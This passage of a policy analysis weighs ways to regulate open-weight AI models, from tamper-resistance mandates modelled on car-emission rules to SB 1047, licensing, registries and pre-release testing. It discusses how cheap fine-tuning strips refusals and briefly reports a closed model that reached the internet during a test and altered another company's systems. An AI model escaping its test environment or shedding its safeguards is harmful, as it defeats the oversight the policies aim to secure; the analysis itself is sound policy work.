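Five manufacturers applied for a suspension of the standard in 1972. Of the 500 test cars for which the EPA had data, one met the standard, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting it. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the suspension because he predicted that the companies could meet the standard in time by improving their catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases by chemical reaction. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to him,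 reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but imposed interim limits. His ruling, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set national limits that most models could meet without a converter. It set stricter limits for California, and he expected every new passenger car shipped there, about a tenth of national sales, to need a converter. Manufacturers would thus use the year to learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them everywhere.

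The first catalytic converters appeared in 1975. According to the EPA's *Milestones*, Congress postponed the full standards in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981.

Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 American patents on emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when the rules tightened, and fell in the 1980s, when they did not. The cost of compliance, their direct measure of regulatory pressure, had no significant effect on these patents, so the statistical evidence that the rules drove patenting rests mostly on timing. The history also supports that link, because carmakers had preferred to adjust their existing engines until the limits became too strict for that.

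Carmakers faced a similar mandate for airbags and took nearly twenty years to make them universal. Gerard and Lave blame the delay on politics and the regulatory process rather than the cost or difficulty of the technology. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA needed Congress to approve any long delay. Lee and colleagues suspect that airbags were also harder to develop than Gerard and Lave suggest.

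American courts have accepted technology forcing in principle. Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (2011) describes a ruling that the EPA could not reject a state's pollution plan on the grounds that a power company found it technologically or economically infeasible. But that case concerned sulphur dioxide, and a rule against publishing weights raises separate questions about free speech.

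### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A smart gun fires only for an authorised user. A 2002 New Jersey law would have barred the state's gun shops from selling any other kind of handgun, starting thirty months after a smart gun was sold anywhere in the United States, according to The Trace (2023).

The deadline therefore depended on somebody bringing a smart gun to market. Gun-rights groups fought to prevent that, and two shops that planned to stock a German model faced boycotts and death threats. Giffords, a gun-safety organisation, notes that the state never implemented the mandate. The law's main sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, conceded that it had become an impediment, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do", as quoted in MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014).

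In 2019 the state relaxed the law to require only that shops stock at least one approved smart gun. Even so, when Biofire began taking orders for a smart gun in 2023, its chief executive refused to submit it for approval, saying a mandate would turn shops against the technology. By June 2026 three smart guns were on sale, according to the Maryland State Police (2026).

New Jersey's law was only one of the obstacles. Magnets could defeat the German gun's lock, and the gun met fiercer opposition than most products do. But the law did not require gunmakers to do research, and it penalized the whole industry once any one of them succeeded.

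A tamper-resistance law could repeat this mistake by taking effect once an agency certified that a workable safeguard existed. Developers who opposed the mandate would then have a reason not to fund or publish research that might trigger it. A fixed start date would avoid this.

### Who has proposed such a duty?

Most prominent proposals do not require published weights to resist tampering. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but it is voluntary and does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

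European law also tends to follow existing good practice rather than require new practice. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the European Commission's definition of "state of the art" for AI standards, under which the term need not include research "still in an experimental stage". If the Commission read the duties on general-purpose models the same way, a developer could argue that it need not use experimental tamper-resistance methods.

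In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House, would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running. It covers companies that offer a model "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes weights would fall outside this definition. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and consider how developers make weights available. If the Secretary extended the definition to downloads, the bill would require a shutdown capability that nobody can yet build for copies on other people's machines.

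Others want developers to add safeguards but would not require them by law. *Beyond the Binary* advises developers that embedding safeguards in the model itself is "essential". In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose an added risk and whether developers can mitigate it.

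Officials may already be applying something close to a safeguard mandate. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the Trump administration accepted the release of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 only after the company demonstrated classifiers that block dangerous requests. Leicht thinks this approach will never work for open models.

### Would forcing work for open weights?

The three American cases suggest that technology forcing needs a target regulators can measure, companies able to do the research, a deadline they believe in, and a way to adjust if the technology is late. Open-weight models meet these conditions only in part.

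Car emissions were also hard to measure. Ruckelshaus complained that manufacturers had used different test procedures and seldom repeated their tests. But emissions are a physical quantity, measured in grams per mile, and exhaust gas does not adapt to the converter. Attackers look for new ways around a model's safeguards, so a tampering test shows only that the model resists the attacks its testers thought of.

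Research capacity is less of a problem. The largest developers can afford the work, and universities and nonprofits, which produced much of the published research on tampering, could supply the technology, as catalyst makers such as Engelhard and Corning did for the car industry. A mandate would give them customers. However, regulators in 1972 had at least one car that met the standard. The nearest equivalent for open weights is filtering training data, and there is no comparable prototype safeguard against hacking.

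The comparison is weakest on what happens when a company misses the deadline. A carmaker would have lost the right to sell the affected cars in the United States, but an open-weight developer can keep its weights private and sell access through an API. For many companies that would be cheaper than inventing a new safeguard, so the law might lead to more closed models rather than safer open ones.

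A safety valve would also have to work differently. A car sold during a suspension pollutes only until its owner scraps it, but weights published during a suspension remain available indefinitely. The court's 1973 reasoning could therefore favor denying a delay for a very dangerous model, because wrongly granting one might do more harm than wrongly refusing it. Regulators also could not start with a tenth of the market, as Ruckelshaus did in California, because nobody can confine a public download to one state. They could instead let the developer offer hosted access, or share the weights with vetted researchers, until a safeguard was ready.

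### A draft standard

A workable law would need to fix at least five things. The terms below are illustrative.

| Element | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Capability tested | Knowledge useful for biological weapons, measured with questions the government keeps secret |
| Attacker's budget | $100 of computing per attack, with the tester supplying the training data |
| Permitted residual performance | No more than 40 percent correct after the most successful attack, on a test where guessing scores 25 percent |
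| Test body | A government laboratory, or an assessor whose pay does not depend on the result |
| Expiry | Twelve months, after which any new upload needs a new test |

Whether a safeguard passes can depend on whether the test counts the average attack or the most successful one. TAR would pass on its reported average biology score after attacks, which was 35.2 percent, but it would fail on the Princeton retests, where the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent.

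The fine-tuning budget matters even more. At the estimated $200 for 10,000 steps, fine-tuning a small model costs two cents a step. Suppose that, in three small models with different safeguards, refusal training fails after 50 steps, unlearning after 500 and data filtering after 15,000. The figure for unlearning is roughly the limit given in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

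| Safeguard | Cost to break | $5 budget | $100 budget | $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | $1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unlearning | $10 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Data filtering | $300 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Two models pass when the attacker's budget is set at $5, but none pass at $1,000. Almost any serious attacker could exceed a budget low enough for any of these models to pass. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars.

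A dollar budget also makes the test easier for larger models to pass. If the cost of a step rises in proportion to the weights in use, the 15,000 steps that cost $300 on a model with 6.9 billion weights would cost about $1,700 on one that uses 40 billion at a time. The larger model would then pass the $1,000 test that the smaller one failed, although it is probably more dangerous. A budget in steps would set the same limit for both models, but it would ignore the higher cost of each step on the larger one.

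Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the attacker's budget includes the cost of data. If it did, and the data cost as much to collect as WMDP's, more than $200,000, data filtering would pass even a test with a $100,000 budget. Unlearning might still fail, since cheap, harmless text can undo it.

### Objections and replies

Critics could object that no benchmark is stable enough to write into law. Developers would train their models to pass a published test, and a secret one would become outdated as models improved. A statute could set only the level of protection and leave the details to an agency, but the agency would then hold most of the power over who may publish models.

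Attacks also get cheaper. If the cost of breaking a safeguard halved every two years, the cost for the filtered model would fall from $300 to $75 in four years, below the $100 minimum. Regulators could require a margin, so that a safeguard would have to cost $800 to break today to still cost $100 in six years. The EPA made a similar allowance when it multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to predict them at 50,000. But catalytic converters wear out gradually, while a new attack can defeat a safeguard suddenly. An expired certificate also wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

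Safeguards may also obstruct the legitimate fine-tuning that makes open weights useful. The standard could include a test for this. For example, if harmless training raises an unprotected model's score on a task from 50 to 70 percent, the rule might require the protected version to gain at least 18 of those 20 points. Data filtering would probably do well on such a test, at least outside biology, and TAR would probably do badly. Some loss may be acceptable. In Ruckelshaus, the court held that Congress had promised buyers only enough cars to meet basic demand, not the same range as before.

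A mandate could also favour large firms, since research and testing costs are no lower for small developers. In 1973 Ford and General Motors were more confident about catalytic converters than Chrysler, the smallest of the three. To help smaller developers, a legislature could exempt less capable models and pay for testing at a public laboratory. A performance standard can also reward newcomers. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, planned to sell cars in 1975 with new engines that cut emissions without a converter.

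## Would pre-release approval amount to a ban?

An approval rule amounts to a ban if developers of open-weight models could almost never satisfy it. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in several US bills, would not affect most open releases, because most use far less training compute. But reviewers would probably reject a model that could help cause a catastrophe, since no known safeguard reliably stops a determined attacker from altering published weights.

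Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed banning such models. Mike Masnick replied in the headline of a July 2026 Techdirt post that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

People who call approval a de facto ban may be making any of four claims:

- No open release could meet the safety standard.
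- The process would cost too much or take too long for developers who earn nothing from a release.
- Developers would have to answer for every later version of their model, without limit.
- Officials would refuse too often, because the public blames them for harm they allow and rarely for benefits they prevent.

A rule could fail on one of these and be fine on the rest.

### What California's SB 1047 required

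State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California legislature passed it that August. Instead of requiring a license, the bill would have had developers assess their own models and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release. But it would have forbidden some releases, and legislators rewrote it several times in response to open-source developers, so its history shows which of their objections a redraft can resolve.

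The final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before release, a developer had to test whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

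The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Early versions of the bill defined this as stopping the model and "all copies and derivative models", which nobody can do once other people have the weights. Read literally, that would have ruled out open release of any covered model. Wiener then narrowed the definition to models the developer controls. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that August that the "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that might be deleted. By then the bill no longer gave grounds for that fear, at least for copies on other people's machines.

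Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, had a more lasting objection. He distinguished releasing a model from deploying it in a product, and argued that a developer cannot ensure that a general-purpose model is safe without knowing how it will be used. He thought legislators should regulate deployment, because by then somebody has chosen a use. The distinction is useful for most harms, but it helps less with an attacker who deploys the model where no regulator will see it.

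Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on concerns about open source.

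The states that have legislated since then chose lighter requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Could any open model meet the standard?

If a law required developers to guarantee that nobody could ever use their models to cause serious harm, no model would qualify for release, whether open or closed, since users get around hosted safeguards too. SB 1047 moved away from anything like a guarantee. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" from developers that a model was safe enough, and the August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", a familiar test from negligence law based on what a sensible developer would have done.

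An open-weight model can meet such a standard in two ways. Its safeguards can survive tampering, or it can be too weak to cause a catastrophe even without them. OpenAI took the second route with gpt-oss-120b, as did Thinking Machines with its Inkling models. Both companies tested altered versions of their models.

The claim that no open release could pass is wrong in general, but it is nearly right for models that become dangerous once altered, because developers have no safeguards that would survive the alteration. Defenders of licensing accept this and say the law is meant to refuse such models. In their view, calling a rule that stops only catastrophic models a ban on open weights exaggerates what it does.

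That reply holds only if the threshold stays in a sensible place. If the law sets an absolute level of danger and open models keep improving as they have, more of the best ones will cross the threshold each year, and after some years the rule will forbid every open model good enough for demanding work. A marginal-risk standard avoids this, but it loosens every time a developer in another country publishes a stronger model. A legislature would have to decide which of these problems it is more willing to accept.

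### Cost and delay

Most non-commercial developers would never reach a threshold like SB 1047's. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, and university and nonprofit models usually cost less. If testing and paperwork cost $3 million, they would add 3 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but more than 50 percent to the cost of DeepSeek's. The cost objection is therefore weak if the threshold is high, but becomes serious if legislators lower the threshold to cover smaller models.

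Delay matters even to rich developers. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a four-month review would roughly double the shorter lag. A developer that sells hosted access could earn money during the review, if the law allowed it, but a nonprofit that only publishes weights could not. A two-week delay, the length Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, would have little effect on either developer.

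A pre-release approval rule would be unworkable if it also covered every altered copy. Even with a lenient standard, an agency that cleared 100 copies each working day would need about 12 years for the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. SB 1047 avoided this problem by exempting nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model from its duties, which raised the question of who would be responsible instead.

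### Who answers for an altered model?

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Wiener added the dollar figure in August 2024 to reassure start-ups that build on open models. Most readers understood the bill to leave the original developer responsible after smaller changes.

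The liability would have been limited. The state would have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and harm from information available elsewhere would not have counted. Civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been capped at 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation ($10 million for a model with $100 million in training compute) and 30 percent for later ones, although the attorney general could also have sought damages.

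But the cutoff left the original developer responsible for the cheapest changes, including removing refusals. The developer would no longer be responsible after a company spent $40 million adapting the model, but would be if a stranger spent $200 making it more dangerous. That is defensible if the developer could foresee the $200 change and test for it, but unfair if the danger came from data or methods nobody anticipated at release. The "reasonable care" standard might have separated the two cases, though developers would not have known until a court ruled.

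*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July text of the FRONTIER bill, lists unauthorised modification of a model's weights among "critical safety incidents". A permissive licence authorises modification, so an altered copy of an open model would not ordinarily be an incident on that ground. Harm from a catastrophic risk would still count as one.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues for a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. One for open weights might protect a developer that had tested a version of its model with refusals removed and published the results. That would address the complaint about unlimited liability, but it would leave some victims with nobody to sue except an anonymous user.

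### Officials who are blamed only for harm

An official who approves a model that later helps kill people will face hearings, but will probably hear no complaints after refusing one that would have helped hospitals or small firms, because nobody can identify the people who lost out. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, complained that Congress had never investigated his agency for failing to approve a drug.

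An official who undervalues a model's benefits could block a release that would do more good than harm. Suppose a model would bring $50 million in benefits and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, so a neutral official would approve it. An official who gives the benefits a tenth of their real weight would count them as only $5 million and refuse. This official would approve the model only if its benefits exceeded $100 million.

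Some of this caution is justified, because nobody can reverse a wrong approval once the weights are public. Even a neutral official should therefore ask for more evidence than they would for a product that its maker can recall. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an official is being prudent or protecting themselves.

Defenders point out that other industries require approval without banning products. The FDA still approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year. Public pressure can also speed up approval. AIDS activists pushed the agency to move faster in the late 1980s, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review targets. Nuclear power is a less favourable example, since American regulators authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, so it doesn't prove that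 licensing caused it.

Both histories suggest that the details of the procedure matter more than whether it is called a licence. An overcautious agency would do far more damage under MONITOR, where the developer waits for approval, than under the July FRONTIER text. Requiring the agency to decide by a deadline and give written reasons for any refusal would limit that damage.

### The dispute over the SAFE draft

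The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its draft text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Critics say the act would require federal permission to publish weights and hold developers responsible for versions that others fine-tune later. Masnick's post appeared four months before the draft and concerned Anthropic's position, so it is not evidence for either claim.

The first claim fits Schiff's MONITOR Act better than SAFE, since the MONITOR Act explicitly requires approval. Under SAFE, a developer might not need a signed permit, but it would still have to wait for government evaluators and could not publish a model that failed federal standards or that the Commerce Secretary blocked. In practice, this may differ little from a licence.

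The sponsors describe the power to stop a model more narrowly. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", while Hashim and colleagues, who favour SAFE, write of a release that "seems unacceptably dangerous". An open-weight model might be unacceptably dangerous without posing an immediate danger, because the danger could emerge months after publication. Maloy defends the bill by saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. That sounds like a demand for evidence, although how much is enough would depend on the standards.

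The critics raise a real question about liability for fine-tuned versions, but they may be overstating how much would fall on the original developer. Hashim and colleagues say that SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions "their models" take against third parties. If someone removes a model's refusals and orders it to attack a hospital, the user intended the attack, and a court might treat it as the user's act. If the altered model instead breaks into the hospital's network while doing an innocent task, the action is unintended, and the victim could argue that the model is still the original developer's. The sponsors could settle this by specifying when a modified model becomes someone else's, as SB 1047 tried to do. Beyer said in November that they were still seeking comments on the text.

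### How many recent releases would have needed approval?

A fair way to judge whether pre-release approval amounts to a ban is to check what share of recent open releases a rule would have covered and what each developer would have had to show. The share of releases blocked is the share covered multiplied by the fraction of covered releases that fail. The table estimates training compute, excluding later training stages, from figures in seven developers' technical reports, using the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token.

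| Model | Weights in use at a time | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, 2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
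| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have covered none of the seven models. A model that uses 40 billion weights at a time, as GLM-5 does, would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. At 10²⁵, the rule would have covered the Meta and Nvidia models, and at 10²⁴ it would have covered all seven, including one from a nonprofit. Seven models are a small sample, and a proper count would include newer models that Hedlin lists, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

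Whether the two largest models would have been approved depends on the standard. If it required that an altered version be unable to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, both would probably have passed, since they were weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company later judged to be below that level. If it required safeguards that survive 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, both would almost certainly have failed. With a threshold of 10²⁴, the safeguard standard would have stopped nearly every model in the table, which would amount to a ban.

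Defenders can say that a 10²⁶ threshold would exempt almost all open models, but it would probably also exempt GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill is the best current argument for having a rule. Newsom made much the same complaint about SB 1047. If legislators lowered the threshold enough to cover GLM-5.3, whether the rule amounted to a ban would depend on how quickly and cheaply a harmless model could get approved.

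## What could a registry or a duty to notify achieve?

A registry or a duty to notify gives a government information about a model but no power to stop its release. How useful that information is depends on what developers file and when.

A register of developers lists companies, their owners and the people to contact, so officials know whom to call or sue when something goes wrong. A register of models has an entry for each release and can help investigators connect an altered copy to its original. A duty to notify the government before release gives defenders time to prepare. For example, officials could test the model and let the maintainers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them.

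Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and a law could make an early-access period standard. A notice containing only the model's name and release date would help defenders little, so the law would also have to give them access to the model.

### The FRONTIER Act's register of developers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a register of companies. A company in either of the bill's two upper tiers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department.

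The statement would give the company's names, its offices and three points of contact. A privately held company would also have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did within the past five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Companies would renew their statements every year, or sooner if the details changed or they transferred ownership of a frontier model. The department would charge fees to cover its costs and publish the list of companies without their contact details.

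The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier June draft did not require such a filing, although New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require ownership and business filings with state agencies.

The statement does not list models. Developers would describe each model in the separate report on their own websites, which they could post upon release. Officials could therefore use the register to find out whom to call about a model, but not to learn that a release was coming. Publishing weights would not trigger a renewal either, since a developer that lets people download a model normally still owns it.

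The register would cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which are already easy to find. Officials might learn something new from the ownership details, such as whether a foreign investor holds a tenth of a private laboratory. But the register would leave out a small developer that alters someone else's model. The specific penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 percent of the annual AI spending of a developer just large enough to register.

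### Notices about encryption code

The United States has had a notification rule for published encryption code since 2000. Exporting such code could require a licence, and posting it online counted as exporting it. In January 2000 a new rule let people publish open-source encryption code without review if they notified the Commerce Department (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2000).

Publishers of encryption source code could notify the department's export-control office in a short email. The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions, *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, required the email to give the sender, the exporter, a contact, the product's name, and either a web address for the code or a copy of it. The email was due by the time of export, and a second copy of the email went to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security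 Agency (NSA) has its headquarters. A developer who asked a mailing list *What should I put in notifications to NSA?* quoted a version of the rule with an nsa.gov address. Publishers who had sent a web address had to write again if the code moved, but not each time they changed the code.

The department dropped most of this requirement in March 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) kept the notice only for "non-standard cryptography" and estimated that notifications about public code would fall by 80 percent. According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, the term generally covers proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* retains the notice requirement for non-standard cryptography. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard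 Cryptography* explains that published code using standard methods is outside the export regulations and needs no notice.

Under the encryption rule, publishers who skipped the email lost their exemption from the licence requirement, which gave them a strong reason to send it. A similar rule for model weights would need its own penalty unless export controls already covered them. It would also need an earlier deadline, because officials notified only at upload could study the model but would have no time to prepare for its release.

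The 2021 change suggests how to keep such a rule narrow. Officials stopped requiring notice for code that used known methods but still required it for the rest. For weights, the law could require notice only when a model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can already do. That is harder to determine, because a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do, while a programmer already knows whether an algorithm is a published standard.

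The United States also briefly required AI developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under President Biden's 2023 executive order (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024, *AI Model Registries*). If a model had potential military uses, developers also had to report planned training, who owned the weights and how the weights were protected. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months, which could have given officials warning of a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

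### Does China's filing rule cover weights?

China created a register of algorithms in 2021 and later extended its rules to generative AI. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers must register algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They have ten days after publication to submit basic details, such as the provider's name and the field of use, along with a self-assessment. The register's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

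Publishing weights does not by itself appear to trigger China's filing duty. The country's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory that only uploads weights could argue that it offers no service, but a company that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would probably have to file. Many large Chinese developers that publish weights also run chatbots, so their models may go through the filing process anyway.

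### Registering the models themselves

McKernon and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a register of models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through an API or by download. Each entry would describe the model's size, training compute, data, architecture, security and test results, and state which components are open. They want officials to know this because governments may later set stricter rules for open models.

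They would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or 10¹⁴ tokens, or with at least 10¹² weights in use at a time. They would also cover a model trained with only 10²³ operations if its training data came mainly from a high-risk field, such as cyberattacks, or if someone had shown that it made such a field easier to enter. GLM-5 is well below the three general thresholds, but GLM-5.3 would probably qualify under the 10²³ threshold because it can build complete cyberattacks.

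A capability test like this creates a timing problem because the duty applies before release, possibly before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, so it could hardly have claimed to be surprised that the model could do so. A developer that ran no tests might more plausibly claim that it didn't know about such an ability.

Downloads are another possible trigger. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* describes a House bill, H.R. 8094, that would impose disclosure duties on companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly downloads, as well as on those above 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a little over three million downloads a month, would fall below the download threshold. Nobody can count downloads until after release, so this trigger would not give advance warning.

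### An example entry, and what happens when the model changes

Suppose a fictional company, Heron Labs, trains a model on 50 trillion tokens and registers it two weeks before release. The model has 400 billion weights and uses all of them at once.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-1, weights and code public, training data withheld |
| Publisher and contact | Heron Labs; security team, available day and night |
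| File hash | 9f2c…41ab |
| Parent model | None |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Tests run | Biology and hacking, with refusals in place and removed |
| Planned release | 15 March 2027 |

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents using a standard formula. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a completely different one. A large model usually consists of many files, so its registry entry would list several hashes. The public version of the entry could leave out detailed test results because they might help attackers choose a model.

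If somebody reposts Heron-1 unchanged under another name, the hashes still match. The register could have identified the copy of GLM-5 that a Hugging Face user posted as X-5, provided the files were unchanged. But the hash no longer matches after any of the common alterations:

| Change | What happens to the model | Parent to record | Do the original tests still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the model from 800 to 200 gigabytes | Heron-1 | Mostly |
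| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | Further training changes some or all of the weights | Heron-1 | The tests with refusals removed are the best guide |
| Merging | Someone combines its weights with another model's | Heron-1 and the other model | Someone should test the result again |

Investigators could compare the weights directly. A weight of 0.5237 might become 0.5 after quantisation or 0.5241 after light fine-tuning. The new file's hash would no longer match the original's, but many of the weights would still be close. Because the original is public, investigators would not need Heron Labs' help. However, someone could disguise the copy by rearranging its internal units without changing its behaviour. They could also train a new model on Heron-1's answers, and its weights need not resemble the original's.

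McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the strongest existing one by about 20 percent in size, training compute, data or performance on a test of dangerous abilities. For Heron-1, the compute margin is 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that reliable tests of dangerous abilities did not yet exist.

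The family rule suits a company's own series of models better than copies that other people have modified. It does help when a company publishes the weights of a previously closed model. Every model in a family must have the same open-source status, so the company would apparently have to register that model in a separate family.

### Anonymous uploads and foreign hosts

People who remove a model's refusals have little reason to register the result, and some will upload it anonymously, so a registration law would depend heavily on hosting sites to find these copies. A site could calculate hashes, reject unregistered models above a certain size and require uploaders to name a parent model. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name one. The site could check that claim by comparing weights, though doing so for every upload would be expensive.

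If a large site refuses to host a model, the uploader could use a foreign host or BitTorrent, which people used to leak LLaMA. Fewer casual users would probably find the model there, but a determined attacker still could.

McKernon and colleagues would also make businesses check that any model they use is registered, if it has to be. They compare this to banks' duty to verify their customers. Companies that used unregistered models would be fined, and developers would face fines based on their annual turnover. This would give foreign developers a reason to register if they wanted business customers in the country. But McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting every private user would waste public resources, and criminals would ignore the rule.

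A draft bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office provides for foreign AI developers to register an agent and for a public registry. An agent gives American courts someone to serve with legal papers, but no control over weights on a foreign server.

### Information without power, and the road to a licence

Critics could also object that a register is of little use if officials cannot act on it. The FRONTIER Act pairs its register with emergency orders, but the register would not show when a model was due to be uploaded, so an order might come too late. Two weeks' notice of each release would make the orders more effective. Officials with no power to block a model could also use that time to warn hospitals or software maintainers.

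Someone would have to read the notices in time to act on them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new Under Secretary's duties, which would include writing safety rules, licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports and running the register. The register's fees would pay only for the register.

Opponents may see registration as a first step towards licensing, and that concern is reasonable. McKernon and colleagues list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the policies a register could later support. However, they deny that they intend a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they recommend against including licences or mandatory standards in the register.

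China's system for regulating AI became stricter. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the country's internet regulator was making AI companies submit their models to a mandatory government review. American encryption policy moved the other way, from licences to notices and then, for most published code, to no notice. A legislature could limit the risk of a filing requirement becoming an approval requirement by making a filing valid on receipt and giving officials no power to reject it. The July FRONTIER text comes close. It makes registration a condition of developing a frontier model but gives the Under Secretary no express power to refuse a complete filing.

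## Which rules lie between a licence and free release?

A government can put conditions on the release of weights without giving any official a general power to refuse it. It could require tests, staged access or a waiting period, or forbid only releases that go beyond what people can already download. It could also regulate hosting sites, or give legal protection to developers who take certain precautions. Small changes in wording would turn several of these rules into licences.

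### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

Under a testing rule, a developer would have to attack its own model by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An outside tester would check the work, and the developer would file the results before publishing the weights. In its 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and make the results public where possible.

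Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues against exempting open models from the review. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version. If open models were exempt, that later version would get less testing than the closed one, even though Meta could not withdraw it after release.

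A blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

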